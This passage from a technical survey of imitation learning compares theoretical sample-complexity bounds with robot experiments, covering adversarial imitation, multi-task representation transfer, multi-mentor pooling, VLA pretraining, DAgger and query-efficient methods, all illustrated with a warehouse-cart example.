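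### Paying with practice instead of demonstrations

If nobody can supply the transition probabilities, the apprentice can learn them by practising in the environment. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but replacing each one can take many practice episodes. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists MB-TAIL, a 2023 method by Xu and colleagues that needs the same order of demonstrations as MIMIC-MD without knowing the transitions. MB-TAIL also needs on the order of H³S²A/ε² practice episodes. For the cart, ignoring constants and logarithms, this means 200 million episodes to reduce the demonstrations from 50,000 to about 7,100.

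Rajaraman and colleagues give a rate of H³SA/ε² for learning from the reward alone, which by the same calculation comes to about two million episodes. They conclude that a good teacher helps much more than reward information. MB-TAIL's practice bound is a hundred times larger than the reward-only figure, probably because the apprentice has to learn the environment well enough for any reward the mentor might have had in mind.

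*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* proposes an algorithm, MB-AIL, for larger problems. In each round, the apprentice practises for one episode, then updates its guess at the reward, looking for one under which the mentor does much better than the apprentice has done so far. It also keeps every model of the environment that explains the practice episodes almost as well as the best one. It then picks the combination of policy and model with the highest predicted reward, which encourages it to try things it is unsure about.

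The number of demonstrations depends on the set of possible rewards, ℛ, while practice also has to deal with the set of possible environments, 𝒫. With the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are

demonstrations: v·log|ℛ|/ε² + log|ℛ|/ε,

practice episodes: of order 1/ε², with a factor that grows with log|ℛ|, log|𝒫| and the difficulty of exploring the environment.

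Here v is the largest variance of the mentor's total reward under any reward in ℛ. If ℛ contains only one function, the apprentice knows the reward and needs no demonstrations.

Unlike the mentor's variance σ² in the analysis of cloning, v includes the environment's randomness. A deterministic mentor on a slippery floor is therefore easy to clone but can still take many demonstrations to match in this way. Suppose the cart's reward is one of 1,000 known functions, so log|ℛ| is 6.9, and the mentor follows one rule at every step, so log|Π| is 139. With v at its maximum of 1/4, MB-AIL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning for targets above about 0.7 on the cart's scale of 50. For stricter targets, cloning needs fewer, because the number it needs grows only as 1/ε.

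The paper also proves lower bounds on both demonstrations and practice. In its worst case, the learner needs of order v/ε² demonstrations, however much it practices. The bound on practice is less informative because it contains a factor of e^(−N), where N is the number of demonstrations. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible environments and a target of 0.2% of the total reward, it falls below one episode after about 20 demonstrations. For most values of v, the first bound requires far more than 20.

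In experiments with simulated walking robots, every method received 64 demonstrations. The table shows total rewards averaged over three runs. OPT-AIL is a competing method that practises without learning a model.

| Task | Mentor | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Practice steps, OPT-AIL | Practice steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
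| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

Practice helped in all three tasks, and learning a model cut the number of steps by more than half. The researchers also tested whether the reward is simpler to represent than the policy. In Walker2d, halving the width of the reward network lowered the score from 4,170 to 4,110, while quartering the width of the policy network lowered it to 705. This fits the theory, though a small policy network may also be harder to train.

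The apprentice has to practise when the demonstrations don't show the mentor's actions, as in a video of a car that doesn't show the driver's hands. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) studies this case in linear MDPs, where d known features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities. The apprentice sees only the features that affect the reward, recorded at separate moments of the mentor's behaviour. The paper proves that the apprentice needs at least on the order of dH²/ε² practice episodes, even with unlimited data from the mentor, because it may know exactly which state the mentor prefers but still has to find out which action leads there.

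They also prove that an apprentice needs at least on the order of H²/ε² recorded moments when the reward weights have a fixed size, even with unlimited practice and a deterministic mentor. Their construction uses a good state and a bad one, and the mentor is in the good state only slightly more than half the time. An apprentice that could see the mentor's actions would need only on the order of 1/ε, so these bounds do not apply to imitation in general.

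Their algorithm matches the lower bound on mentor data but not the lower bound on practice episodes. For a task with 10 features, an effective horizon of 50 steps and a target gap of 5, about 100 recorded moments are both necessary and sufficient, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of practice episodes needed is between 1,000 and 2.5 billion.

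## Knowledge carried over from other tasks and mentors

The cart needed far fewer demonstrations with the 10 groups of squares, but somebody had to know the groups beforehand. Without that knowledge, the apprentice could learn a grouping from recordings of many other tasks on the same floor, such as sweeping, fetching parcels and driving to the charger. If the mentors in all these tasks treat the loading bay as one region, the apprentice can do the same in a new task.

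Such a grouping is a representation, a function that turns the state into a simpler description. Each task then has its own small rule for choosing the action from that description.

### Splitting the cost of a shared representation

There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign 100 squares to 10 groups, and the logarithm of this number is 230. Once the groups are fixed, the logarithm of the number of rules for a task is 13.9, as before. Suppose the apprentice learns T tasks together by picking one grouping and T rules that match all the demonstrations. If the mentors are deterministic, the earlier elimination argument carries over, and the average value gap across the tasks is at most ε once each task has

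n ≥ (R/ε) · [ (230 + log(1/δ)) / T + 13.9 ]

demonstrations. The tasks split the cost of the grouping between them, while each pays in full for its own rule. For the cart, this comes to about 370 demonstrations per task with ten tasks and 160 with a hundred, compared with about 1,400 for a task learned separately.

A new task then needs only about 170 demonstrations, provided that the learned grouping is right for it. If every earlier mentor took the same direction in the loading bay as in the aisle beside the chargers, the apprentice can't tell the two regions apart from the recordings and may merge them. If it does, no number of demonstrations will let it learn a new task that requires different directions there. If each task's directions were random, 11 of the 45 pairs of groups would look identical on average after one task, but only 0.2 after four. Real tasks on one floor may resemble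 each other much more than random ones would. The earlier mentors must also have visited the squares that matter in the new task.

*Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantee of this kind for imitation. Its representation turns each state into a list of numbers, and each task's rule is linear in those numbers. The paper assumes that all tasks have the same states and actions, that the mentors are deterministic, that one representation works for every mentor, and that the old and new tasks are drawn independently from the same source.

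The error per step in their bound has a part that depends on the size of the class of representations and shrinks as the apprentice sees more tasks. Another part depends on the number of actions A and shrinks only with demonstrations of the new task. For a finite class Φ of representations, the requirements are of order

H⁴ · log|Φ| / ε² earlier tasks, and H⁴ · A / ε² demonstrations of the new task,

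leaving out a factor for the size of the numbers in the representation. The new task's requirement doesn't depend on Φ at all, which is the point of the theorem. The figures themselves are far too pessimistic to use. For the cart, the new task alone would need on the order of a million demonstrations, many more than the 1,400 or so that are enough without any earlier tasks. Arora and colleagues say that their comparison with learning from scratch is only qualitative, because it sets one upper bound against another.

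### A numerical example with two terms

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems*, obtained a much sharper bound for a narrower class of problems. In their setting, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and every mentor's action is a linear function of the state plus noise. The mentors share a summary of k numbers, computed from a state of d_x numbers, and each mentor turns the summary into an action of d_u numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the apprentice's squared error in predicting the new mentor's actions is at most

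k·d_x / (recorded steps from all earlier tasks) + k·d_u / (recorded steps from the new task),

in units of the mentor's own random variation. An apprentice that learns from scratch has an error of order d_u·d_x divided by the steps from the new task.

For example, a machine might have 100 sensor readings and four motors, and its mentors might need only 10 combinations of the readings. Twenty earlier tasks, each with 20 demonstrations of 50 steps, provide 20,000 steps, so the shared term is 10 × 100 / 20,000 = 0.05. With 16 demonstrations of the new task, or 800 steps, the other term is 10 × 4 / 800 = 0.05, for a total of 0.1. From scratch, the apprentice would need 80 demonstrations, or 4,000 steps, to reach 0.1.

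The shared term stays at 0.05 no matter how many demonstrations of the new task the apprentice gets. An apprentice that keeps the learned summary fixed can therefore do worse than one that starts from scratch with plenty of data. This happened in one of Arora and colleagues' experiments, in which a simulated swimmer had to move at different target velocities. Adding mentors always helped, but with a summary learned from only two or four, the apprentice did worse than one trained from scratch on enough demonstrations.

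For tasks to be similar enough, Zhang and colleagues require the machine to respond to actions in the same way in every task. Together, the earlier mentors' rules must use every part of the summary that the new mentor relies on, and the earlier recordings must cover the kinds of state the new mentor visits. The bound gets worse in proportion as that coverage gets thinner. There must also be enough earlier mentors. With only two, the 10-number summary could store each mentor's four motor commands and contain nothing useful to a third.

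For more general tasks, Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, point out that Arora and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over new tasks, not for any particular one. They add a diversity constant that relates the earlier tasks to the new one, and their bound weakens as diversity falls. But they have no practical way to measure diversity before training. Halving the part of the bound due to the new task's data also takes 16 times as many demonstrations. In their simulations, data from other tasks helped a running cheetah and a two-legged walker but made little difference in two simpler environments.

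### Pooling mentors who want different things

Other mentors can also help with the same task, even if their goals differ. One cart driver may want to finish quickly and another to save the battery, but both steer round the same shelves. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies such mentors when each one's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

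Training one apprentice on all the recordings together can fail badly. It may learn to drive fast in some places and cautiously in others, which suits neither mentor's goal. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues construct a task in which another policy beats this apprentice on every objective by at least a third of the maximum reward, even when the apprentice has unlimited data. Training a separate apprentice on each mentor's recordings avoids the problem but makes no use of what the mentors have in common.

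The MA-BC algorithm looks for states in which two mentors took different actions. Each apprentice learns only from its own mentor in those states and from all the mentors everywhere else. An apprentice can thus learn how to act in a state that its own mentor never visited in the recordings. If the mentors would have disagreed there, the apprentice copies the wrong one, so every mentor still has to provide enough data to cover the states where they disagree.

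The guarantee for deterministic mentors has one term for each kind of state. With S_same states on which all the mentors agree and S_diff others, the distance from the Pareto front is at most

H²/e · ( C · S_same / N + S_diff / N_own ),

where N counts the recorded steps from all mentors, N_own counts those from the apprentice's own mentor, and H is the effective length of a task in which later rewards count for less. The factor C is the largest ratio, over the shared states, between how often this mentor visits a state and how often the pooled recordings do.

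Suppose the cart's mentors agree on 90 of the 100 squares and contribute equally. The table gives the number of steps needed from each mentor for a distance of 5 with an effective length of 50.

| Mentors | C | Recorded steps per mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Each learned separately | – | 18,400 |
| 2 | 1 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 5 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 10 | 18,400 |

In the last row, this mentor visits some shared square that none of the others reach, and the guarantee gives no saving. The theorem assumes that each recorded step is an independent sample. The 50 steps of one demonstration are not independent, so we can't divide these figures by 50 to get the number of demonstrations.

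Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that must produce a policy for each mentor can do better by more than a constant factor, so both terms are unavoidable, including the factor C. As expected, in their experiments on three small simulated tasks, apprentices trained on all the data together never reached the Pareto front, while MA-BC reached it with less data than separate apprentices. Its advantage grew when random starting positions made the mentors' paths overlap more.

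Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that two neighbouring policies on the Pareto front are linked by a chain of Pareto-optimal policies, each differing from the last in a single state. The chain may be long, so two mentors can still disagree in most states, and how many states real mentors agree on remains an empirical question.

### How much task data pretraining replaces

In robotics, engineers now routinely pretrain a large network on recordings of many tasks and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on demonstrations of the task they care about. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute measured the benefit in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) by comparing fine-tuned networks with ones trained from scratch on a single task. They pretrained the fine-tuned networks on almost 1,700 hours of robot recordings,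 about 1,150 of them from public collections. In the real-world trials, the evaluators didn't know which network was running, and they tested the networks in random order from matching starting positions.

On five long simulated kitchen tasks that were absent from pretraining, the pretrained network needed less than 30% of the task data to match the network trained from scratch. The team estimated this figure by interpolating between a few data sizes and averaging over the tasks. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, the pretrained network used 15% of the data and completed a larger share of the task's milestones than a network trained from scratch on all of it. The full set had 229 demonstrations, according to the evaluation records in *Data from: A careful examination* (2026), so 15% is about 34. The team concludes that new tasks need three to five times less data in demanding conditions.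 Pretraining took far more recordings than it saved on any one task, so it reduces the total needed only if many tasks share the pretrained network.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) extended the comparison to a wider range of demonstration counts, using a cheap robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. It compared π0.5, a vision-language-action model, with ACT, a smaller network trained from scratch apart from its image encoder. π0.5 combines a network pretrained on images and text with a part that produces movements, and it had also learned from many robots. The table shows successes out of 40 attempts.

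| Demonstrations | ACT, from scratch | π0.5, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 |

In Cowling's comparison, how many demonstrations pretraining saved depended on the target success rate. To succeed in roughly 40% of attempts, ACT needed about four times as many demonstrations as the pretrained π0.5. To succeed in 90%, ACT needed 100 demonstrations, while π0.5 never reached that rate. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations could be due to chance. π0.5 may also have been undertrained on the larger datasets, because Cowling gave every model the same number of training steps however much data it had. Pretraining's advantage at 12 and 25 demonstrations is too large to be due to chance.

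The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on which pretrained model is used. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six pretrained models on groups of ten simulated tasks. On one group, five of the six succeeded in 97% to 99% of attempts after training on all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, or five per task, the same five ranged from 31% to 94%. π0.5 needed between a fifth and a half as many demonstrations as its predecessor π0, which has the same architecture but different pretraining. Newer models weren't always better. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 reached 45% with 25 demonstrations, while the later N1.6 reached 31% with 50, although N1.6 reportedly does better without fine-tuning. The study trained no model from scratch, so it compares kinds of pretraining but doesn't measure how many demonstrations pretraining saves in total.

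Practice on a closely related task can help even a model that has already had broad pretraining. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm learned to move a chess king, using a model fine-tuned from π0.5 either directly on real demonstrations or first on a simulation of the task. With 32 real demonstrations, it succeeded in 0 of 25 trials without simulation and 7 with it; with 128, in 2 and 18; and with 256, in 5–10 and 14–17. Simulation plus 32 real demonstrations therefore did about as well as 256 real demonstrations alone. *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026) also found that pretraining on 75 hours of simulated demonstrations had a benefit over training from scratch on five real tasks, with one or two hours of real demonstrations per task.

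Demonstrations can differ in how long they take to record and how much they teach, so comparing their number alone can mislead. *FOMI* (2026) compared demonstrations recorded with a hand-held device to those given by steering the robot itself. π0.5 succeeded in 42% of attempts after fine-tuning on 25 hand-held demonstrations per task, 59% after 50 and 78% after 100. After fine-tuning on 25 demonstrations given by steering the robot, it succeeded in 70.5%. At the reported recording speeds, 25 of these take about half an hour, as do 50 hand-held ones, so steering was the better use of that time if a robot was available.

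### Where pretraining gave no saving or did harm

The Toyota team found one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, on which the fine-tuned network did clearly worse than the one trained from scratch. The fine-tuned network succeeded in 33.5% of attempts, and in almost half of all attempts the robot never left its starting position. When the team changed the test conditions, this problem disappeared, but the fine-tuned network then did worse than the one trained from scratch on a plate-stacking task. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained networks did not consistently beat single-task ones, even on tasks included in pretraining.

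Cowling saw a similar failure in SmolVLA, a smaller pretrained model. After 100 demonstrations, it succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts, compared with 37 for ACT. Across all data sizes, the arm never started moving in 47% of attempts. In the demonstrations, the operator paused for a few seconds before moving. A different policy with the same problem mostly recovered once Cowling cut the pause from its training data, so SmolVLA may have failed more because of the demonstrations than because of its pretraining.

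Pretraining on the wrong kind of information can be useless. *FlowScope* (2026), a surgical robot study, pretrained one policy to predict how points in the scene move in three dimensions and another on the motion of the robot's arms. With half the demonstrations, the policy pretrained on scene motion picked up its object in 52% of trials, as often as a policy trained from scratch on all the demonstrations. The policy pretrained on arm motion succeeded in 26% of trials, compared with 28% for one trained from scratch on the same half.

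### More demonstrations or more variety

If an apprentice has to work in places it has never seen, the most useful extra demonstrations come from new places. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) measured this with over 40,000 demonstrations collected using hand-held grippers. For tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat, the researchers varied the number of objects and environments from 1 to 32 and the number of demonstrations for each up to about 120. They tested each policy on objects or in environments absent from its training data.

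Performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects. Adding demonstrations in the same environment helped at first, but using all of the recordings instead of half made almost no difference. More environments helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Lin and colleagues recommend about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. Four people collected enough data for two further tasks in one afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded in about 90% of attempts in new environments with new objects. The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) likewise reports that repeated demonstrations with one scene and object stop helping after about fifty.

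One term in Arora and colleagues' bound behaves the same way. It shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of earlier tasks, regardless of how many demonstrations each task has. If we treat each environment as a task, more demonstrations in the same environment don't reduce this term. The comparison is loose because the apprentice in the theorem gets some demonstrations of the new task, while Lin and colleagues' apprentice got none from the new environment.

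### How the measurements compare with the theory

Toyota's results fit the idea that earlier tasks can supply the data for learning the part that tasks share. With 15% of the data for the new tasks, performance rose measurably each time the pretraining set grew, from nothing to a quarter, half and all of Toyota's own tasks, and then to those tasks plus the public recordings. With plenty of data for the new task, less pretraining was sometimes enough. But nobody has measured the diversity of these tasks or the size of the policy classes, so the experiments can't confirm the rates in the bounds or the number of demonstrations the bounds require.

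The theorems also assume that the apprentice keeps the representation fixed and learns only a small rule for the new task, whereas engineers often adjust the whole network. Chand and Villa Floran came closer to this assumption by freezing the part of each model that processes images and text. The recent GR00T models lost at most 6 percentage points. π0 fell from 85% to 30% on the longest tasks, and π0.5 from 98% to 47%. This is probably because GR00T's developers had also kept that part largely frozen during pretraining, whereas the developers of π0 and π0.5 had trained it together with the part that produces movements, although the models differ in other ways. The part left to learn still had between 0.6 and 1.6 billion adjustable numbers, far more than the small rule the theorems assume.

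Freezing may also explain why π0.5 stopped improving on Cowling's arm, since Cowling had frozen the same part of the model. Its success rate levelled off at around 70%, much as the bound for a fixed representation levels off when the new task has plenty of data. Training all of π0.5 for longer on the same 200 demonstrations would show whether the limit came from the frozen part, the short training or the pretraining.

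## Asking the mentor during practice

All the demonstrations so far, including those from other tasks, show a mentor acting in states that the mentor reached. If the mentor is available during practice, the apprentice can drive the cart itself and ask what the mentor would do in the states its own mistakes lead to. How many demonstrations these questions replace depends on how much harm a wrong action does, whether the mentor uses one rule throughout, and whether we count episodes or individual answers.

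### How DAgger works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). It works in rounds:

1. The mentor drives, and the apprentice trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The apprentice drives with its current policy.
3. For every state on that drive, the mentor says what the right action would have been.
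4. The apprentice adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, the apprentice keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

In early rounds, the mentor can also control a random share of the steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

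The aim is a low error rate in the states the apprentice itself reaches, which is hard to minimise directly because changing the policy also changes those states. Ross and colleagues treat each round as a move in online learning, where a learner commits to a policy before seeing the examples used to score it. For suitable loss functions, a learner that always picks the policy with the best record so far has an average loss close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. In DAgger, each round's examples come from states reached by the policy the apprentice chose for that round, so at least one of those policies must do nearly as well in its own states as the best single policy does on the whole collection. If the policy class contains a deterministic mentor's policy, that best single policy makes no mistakes.

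In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a linear rule to steer from the screen image, with a human as the mentor. Cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the human's laps were much alike and included few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., where the mentor was a planning program, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings didn't show how to get free. DAgger's player also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner then provided the actions it would take from those positions. In later rounds, the player travelled about 3,000 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

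A linear rule can hardly reproduce a human driver or a planner exactly, so these games don't show whether asking the mentor helps when the apprentice's policy class contains the mentor's policy. Foster and colleagues add that experiments favouring interactive methods typically haven't separated the effect of asking from the effect of the loss function.

### What a wrong action costs

The theory of DAgger depends on how much a single wrong action can cost if the mentor takes over straight afterwards. This quantity, the recoverability μ, is the largest value of

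Q_h(x, π*(x)) − Q_h(x, a)

over all states x, actions a and steps h, or zero if no action is worse than the mentor's. As before, Q_h(x, a) is the expected reward from taking action a and then letting the mentor make all later choices. If a wrong turn costs the cart one step's reward and the mentor can carry on as usual, μ is 1. If it drops the cart into a pit for the rest of the episode, μ can be as large as 50.

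To see how μ enters the bound, suppose the apprentice drives for the first t steps and the mentor drives for the rest. Moving the handover one step later gives the apprentice one more decision. This costs at most μ if the apprentice's action differs from the mentor's, and nothing if it is the same. Moving the handover from the first step to the end of the episode therefore gives

value gap ≤ μHε,

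where ε is the apprentice's average error rate in its own states. Cloning's bound of εH² uses the error rate in the mentor's states instead. At the same error rate, DAgger's bound for the cart is 50 times smaller when μ = 1.

A small μ doesn't protect a cloned policy in the same way, because μ describes what happens when the mentor takes over. The cloned policy has to recover by itself, in states that no demonstration shows. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a set of small environments. Even where the mentor could recover in one step, a cloned policy with error rate ε can lose on the order of εH². The paper also finds that where recovery takes k steps, DAgger's loss is on the order of kHε, and where recovery is impossible, every method can lose on the order of εH².

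For a finite policy class and a deterministic mentor, Foster and colleagues give DAgger a bound of order

value gap ≤ μH·log|Π| / n,

where n now counts practice episodes in which the mentor labels every state. They know of no interactive method with a better bound for finite classes in general.

### When DAgger's bound beats cloning's

Cloning's bound is of order R·log|Π|/n. With a reward at each step, R equals H, so DAgger's bound appears to be worse by a factor of μ. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a finer version of DAgger's bound, which replaces H·log|Π| with the sum of log|Π_h| over the steps, where Π_h is the set of rules that the apprentice considers for step h alone.

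If the mentor may use a separate rule at each step, these logarithms add up to log|Π|. DAgger's bound is then μ·log|Π|/n, with an extra logarithm of H, so asking the mentor replaces the reward range R with μ in the bound. If the mentor uses one rule throughout, every Π_h is as large as the whole class, and the sum is H·log|Π| again. The table shows the results for the cart with a target gap of 5, leaving out constants and confidence terms.

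| Mentor's rule | Cloning | DAgger, μ = 1 | DAgger, μ = 10 | DAgger, μ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step | 69,300 | 1,390 | 13,900 | 69,300 |
| The same at every step | 1,390 | 1,390 | 13,900 | 69,300 |

Asking the mentor can thus save a factor of 50 when each step has its own rule and mistakes are easy to recover from. With one rule for all steps, DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's unless μ is below 1. The larger figures in the bottom row are only upper bounds, so they don't prove that DAgger does worse than cloning there. Nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps, and Foster and colleagues stress that the bounds show no gain in this case.

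For small state spaces, *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reports a DAgger bound of order μSH/n, where S is the number of states. The bound for copying is of order SH²/n, which is again larger by a factor of H/μ.

### When the answers add nothing

The warehouse with the pit, the worst case that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed, shows why μ has to appear in the bound. Suppose the apprentice asks about square 17 at step 30 and the mentor says "north". If the apprentice goes north, it reaches a new square and can ask again. If it goes anywhere else, it falls into the pit, where the mentor's answers reveal nothing about the other squares. The apprentice therefore learns most by obeying every answer, which produces an ordinary demonstration, so n episodes of questions teach it no more than n recordings.

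Asking the mentor isn't guaranteed to help even when mistakes do little harm. It doesn't help in the environment used to prove the H/n lower bound for a single rule, where μ is only 1.

### Where questions help far more than the bounds suggest

These limits apply to the worst environment for a family of policy classes. Foster and colleagues also construct particular environments in which asking the mentor vastly reduces the data needed, for reasons unrelated to the length of the task.

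In one of them, an episode has only two steps. The mentor's first choice is random and follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple rule can correct a bad first choice at the second step. An apprentice with only recordings has to learn the complicated pattern, because the recordings don't show how to correct a choice the mentor didn't make. If it must pick a policy from its class, it needs on the order of N demonstrations, where log|Π| is of order N. With DAgger, the apprentice can make a poor first choice, ask what to do next and learn the correction. It then needs on the order of log(1/δ) episodes, however large N is.

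In another construction, the mentor not only names the right action but also says how much worse each of the others would be. Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe (2014) uses such answers, but earlier theory showed only that it was no worse than DAgger. In this construction, AggreVaTe matches the mentor after on the order of log(1/δ) episodes. The gain requires both these values and the freedom to ask about the states the apprentice itself reaches. An apprentice still needs on the order of N demonstrations if it has only recordings with the values written next to every state, or if the mentor answers its questions with actions alone.

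The last construction takes the environment used to prove the H/n lower bound and adds a state where the mentor's action reveals which of the two candidate policies is the mentor's. The mentor never goes there, so no demonstration includes it. DAgger doesn't go there either, because it practises with policies that imitate the mentor. An apprentice that deliberately goes to this state and asks the mentor what to do there can identify the mentor's policy after on the order of log(1/δ) episodes, even if wrong actions do as much harm as possible.

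Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, but the examples do suggest that an apprentice should sometimes choose where to practise based on what it could learn there. DAgger doesn't do this.

### Teachers who shorten exploration

Sometimes the apprentice observes the rewards it receives but would take far too long to find them on its own. In *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010) study an apprentice that practises for an episode, after which a teacher may demonstrate a better run from the same starting point. The apprentice uses both runs to improve its model of the environment, then plans with that model. Because it observes rewards, it can learn to perform better than its teacher.

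Their main example is a combination lock. A lock with 20 two-way switches has 2²⁰, or about a million, settings. If only one opens it, each failed attempt rules out only one setting, so an apprentice on its own may have to try nearly all of them. One demonstration reveals the right setting. If some switches don't matter, the apprentice starts by assuming that they all do, and drops a switch from its rule when a demonstration shows the lock opening with that switch in a different position. Each demonstration it needs after the first eliminates at least one switch, so it needs at most about 20.

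The general proof covers any environment whose model an apprentice can learn with a limited number of wrong predictions. In each episode, one of the following happens:

- The apprentice's own run is likely to expose a wrong prediction.
- The apprentice does about as well as the teacher.
- The teacher's demonstration is likely to expose a wrong prediction.

Since the number of wrong predictions is limited, the apprentice can do clearly worse than the teacher in only a limited number of episodes.

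Walsh and colleagues also tested the method on a small Lego robot that had to learn a taxi task from a human at the controls. It needed five demonstrations when it already knew how the walls behaved and ten when it didn't. In a simulated task of stacking three blocks, one demonstration from an optimal teacher was enough for the apprentice to learn which conditions each action requires. The apprentice took longer with a teacher who used unreliable actions half the time, but it eventually performed optimally.

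A teacher who steps in after every poor episode may waste demonstrations on things the apprentice could learn alone. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison have the apprentice report the reward it expects before each episode. The teacher gives a demonstration only if that figure is well below what the teacher would earn. Suppose the teacher would earn 40 and demonstrates only when the apprentice expects less than 37.5. An apprentice that expects 45 but will earn 20 gets no help, because it will discover its mistake by running the episode. An apprentice that expects 30 gets a demonstration, because it is unaware of something the teacher can do and may never try it. The number of demonstrations then depends only on how often the apprentice's model undervalues a policy.

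### Counting answers instead of episodes

In DAgger, the mentor labels all 50 steps of every practice episode, and the comparison with cloning counts those 50 labels as one demonstration. Li and Zhang (2024) count each label separately in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, which changes the comparison sharply even when the mentor uses the same rule at every step.

Their method, STAGGER, asks one question per episode. The apprentice runs its current policy, picks one state from the run at random, asks for the mentor's action there and updates its policy at once. At the end, it keeps all the policies it has used and picks one at random for each new episode. For a deterministic mentor in the policy class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

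value gap ≤ μH·(log|Π| + 2·log(1/δ)) / (number of answers).

For the cart with one rule throughout and μ = 1, this comes to about 1,450 answers. The direct bound for cloning is 1,420 demonstrations, which contain about 71,000 recorded actions. The two methods need almost the same number of episodes, but a mentor who is asked during practice supplies one action per episode instead of 50.

In this analysis, one answer can teach the apprentice as much as an episode of answers or a 50-action recording, because the apprentice updates after each answer. With DAgger, the policy stays fixed for a whole episode, so later in that episode the mentor may point out a mistake that the first answer already exposed. The apprentice may also learn nothing new from most of the 50 actions in a recording.

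Answering a question probably takes the mentor more effort than recording an action, since the mentor has to consider an unfamiliar situation out of context. Li and Zhang write C for the ratio of the effort per question to the effort per recorded action, and conclude from the bounds that asking takes less total effort when C is well below R/μ. The break-even points for the cart are as follows.

| μ | Answers needed | Recorded actions needed for cloning | Break-even cost of an answer, in recorded actions |
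|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,450 | 70,800 | 49 |
| 10 | 14,500 | 70,800 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 72,300 | 70,800 | 1 |

This accounting treats practice as free. That is reasonable in a simulator, but less so for a real cart that needs 1,450 supervised runs.

According to Cohen and colleagues, a 2014 method by Kshitij Judah and colleagues actively chooses its questions and needs on the order of H·log(H³/ε) answers to reach an error rate of ε, where H is the number of steps. The cloning method it improves on needs H³/ε. For 50 steps and an error rate of 10%, that is about 700 answers compared with 1.25 million, ignoring constants. The 2014 method assumes a deterministic mentor and a policy class of limited complexity.

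Recordings and questions can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Li and Zhang construct an environment in which a driver normally follows the edge of a cliff and occasionally drifts onto a safe slope. A mistake at the edge ends all rewards for the rest of the episode, while a mistake on the slope leads to a rest area that the driver can leave only if it knows how. The mentor never enters the rest area, so a policy cloned from recordings gets stuck there. An apprentice that starts with questions alone keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn much.

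The combined method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that contradicts the recordings and then asks questions as before. In this environment, it learns about the cliff edge from a few recordings and learns the way out of the rest area by asking a question there. To match the mentor, it needs on the order of S/H demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, and a fixed number of questions. Cloning can still lose reward of order H even with on the order of S demonstrations, as can STAGGER with HS answers.

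In a simulation with 200 cliff-edge states and 1,000 slope states, 800 recorded actions were enough for the combination to do much better than either method alone. With only 200, the apprentice still had to learn the cliff edge by practice. On four simulated walking robots, STAGGER matched or beat cloning in several tasks with half as many labelled states, though it gained less in the easier ones. When each answer used as much of the labelling budget as two recorded actions, the combination did best if it started with a suitable number of recordings. The theorems don't cover the robot tests, because the robots' actions are continuous.

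### An apprentice that never starts over

All these methods assume that the environment resets, so an apprentice that drives off a cliff in training can start again. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and consider a single run that never resets, in which a mistake could have permanent consequences. Their example is a sales representative, who can't start over with a client. The environment and the mentor may both be random, and either may depend on everything that has happened so far.

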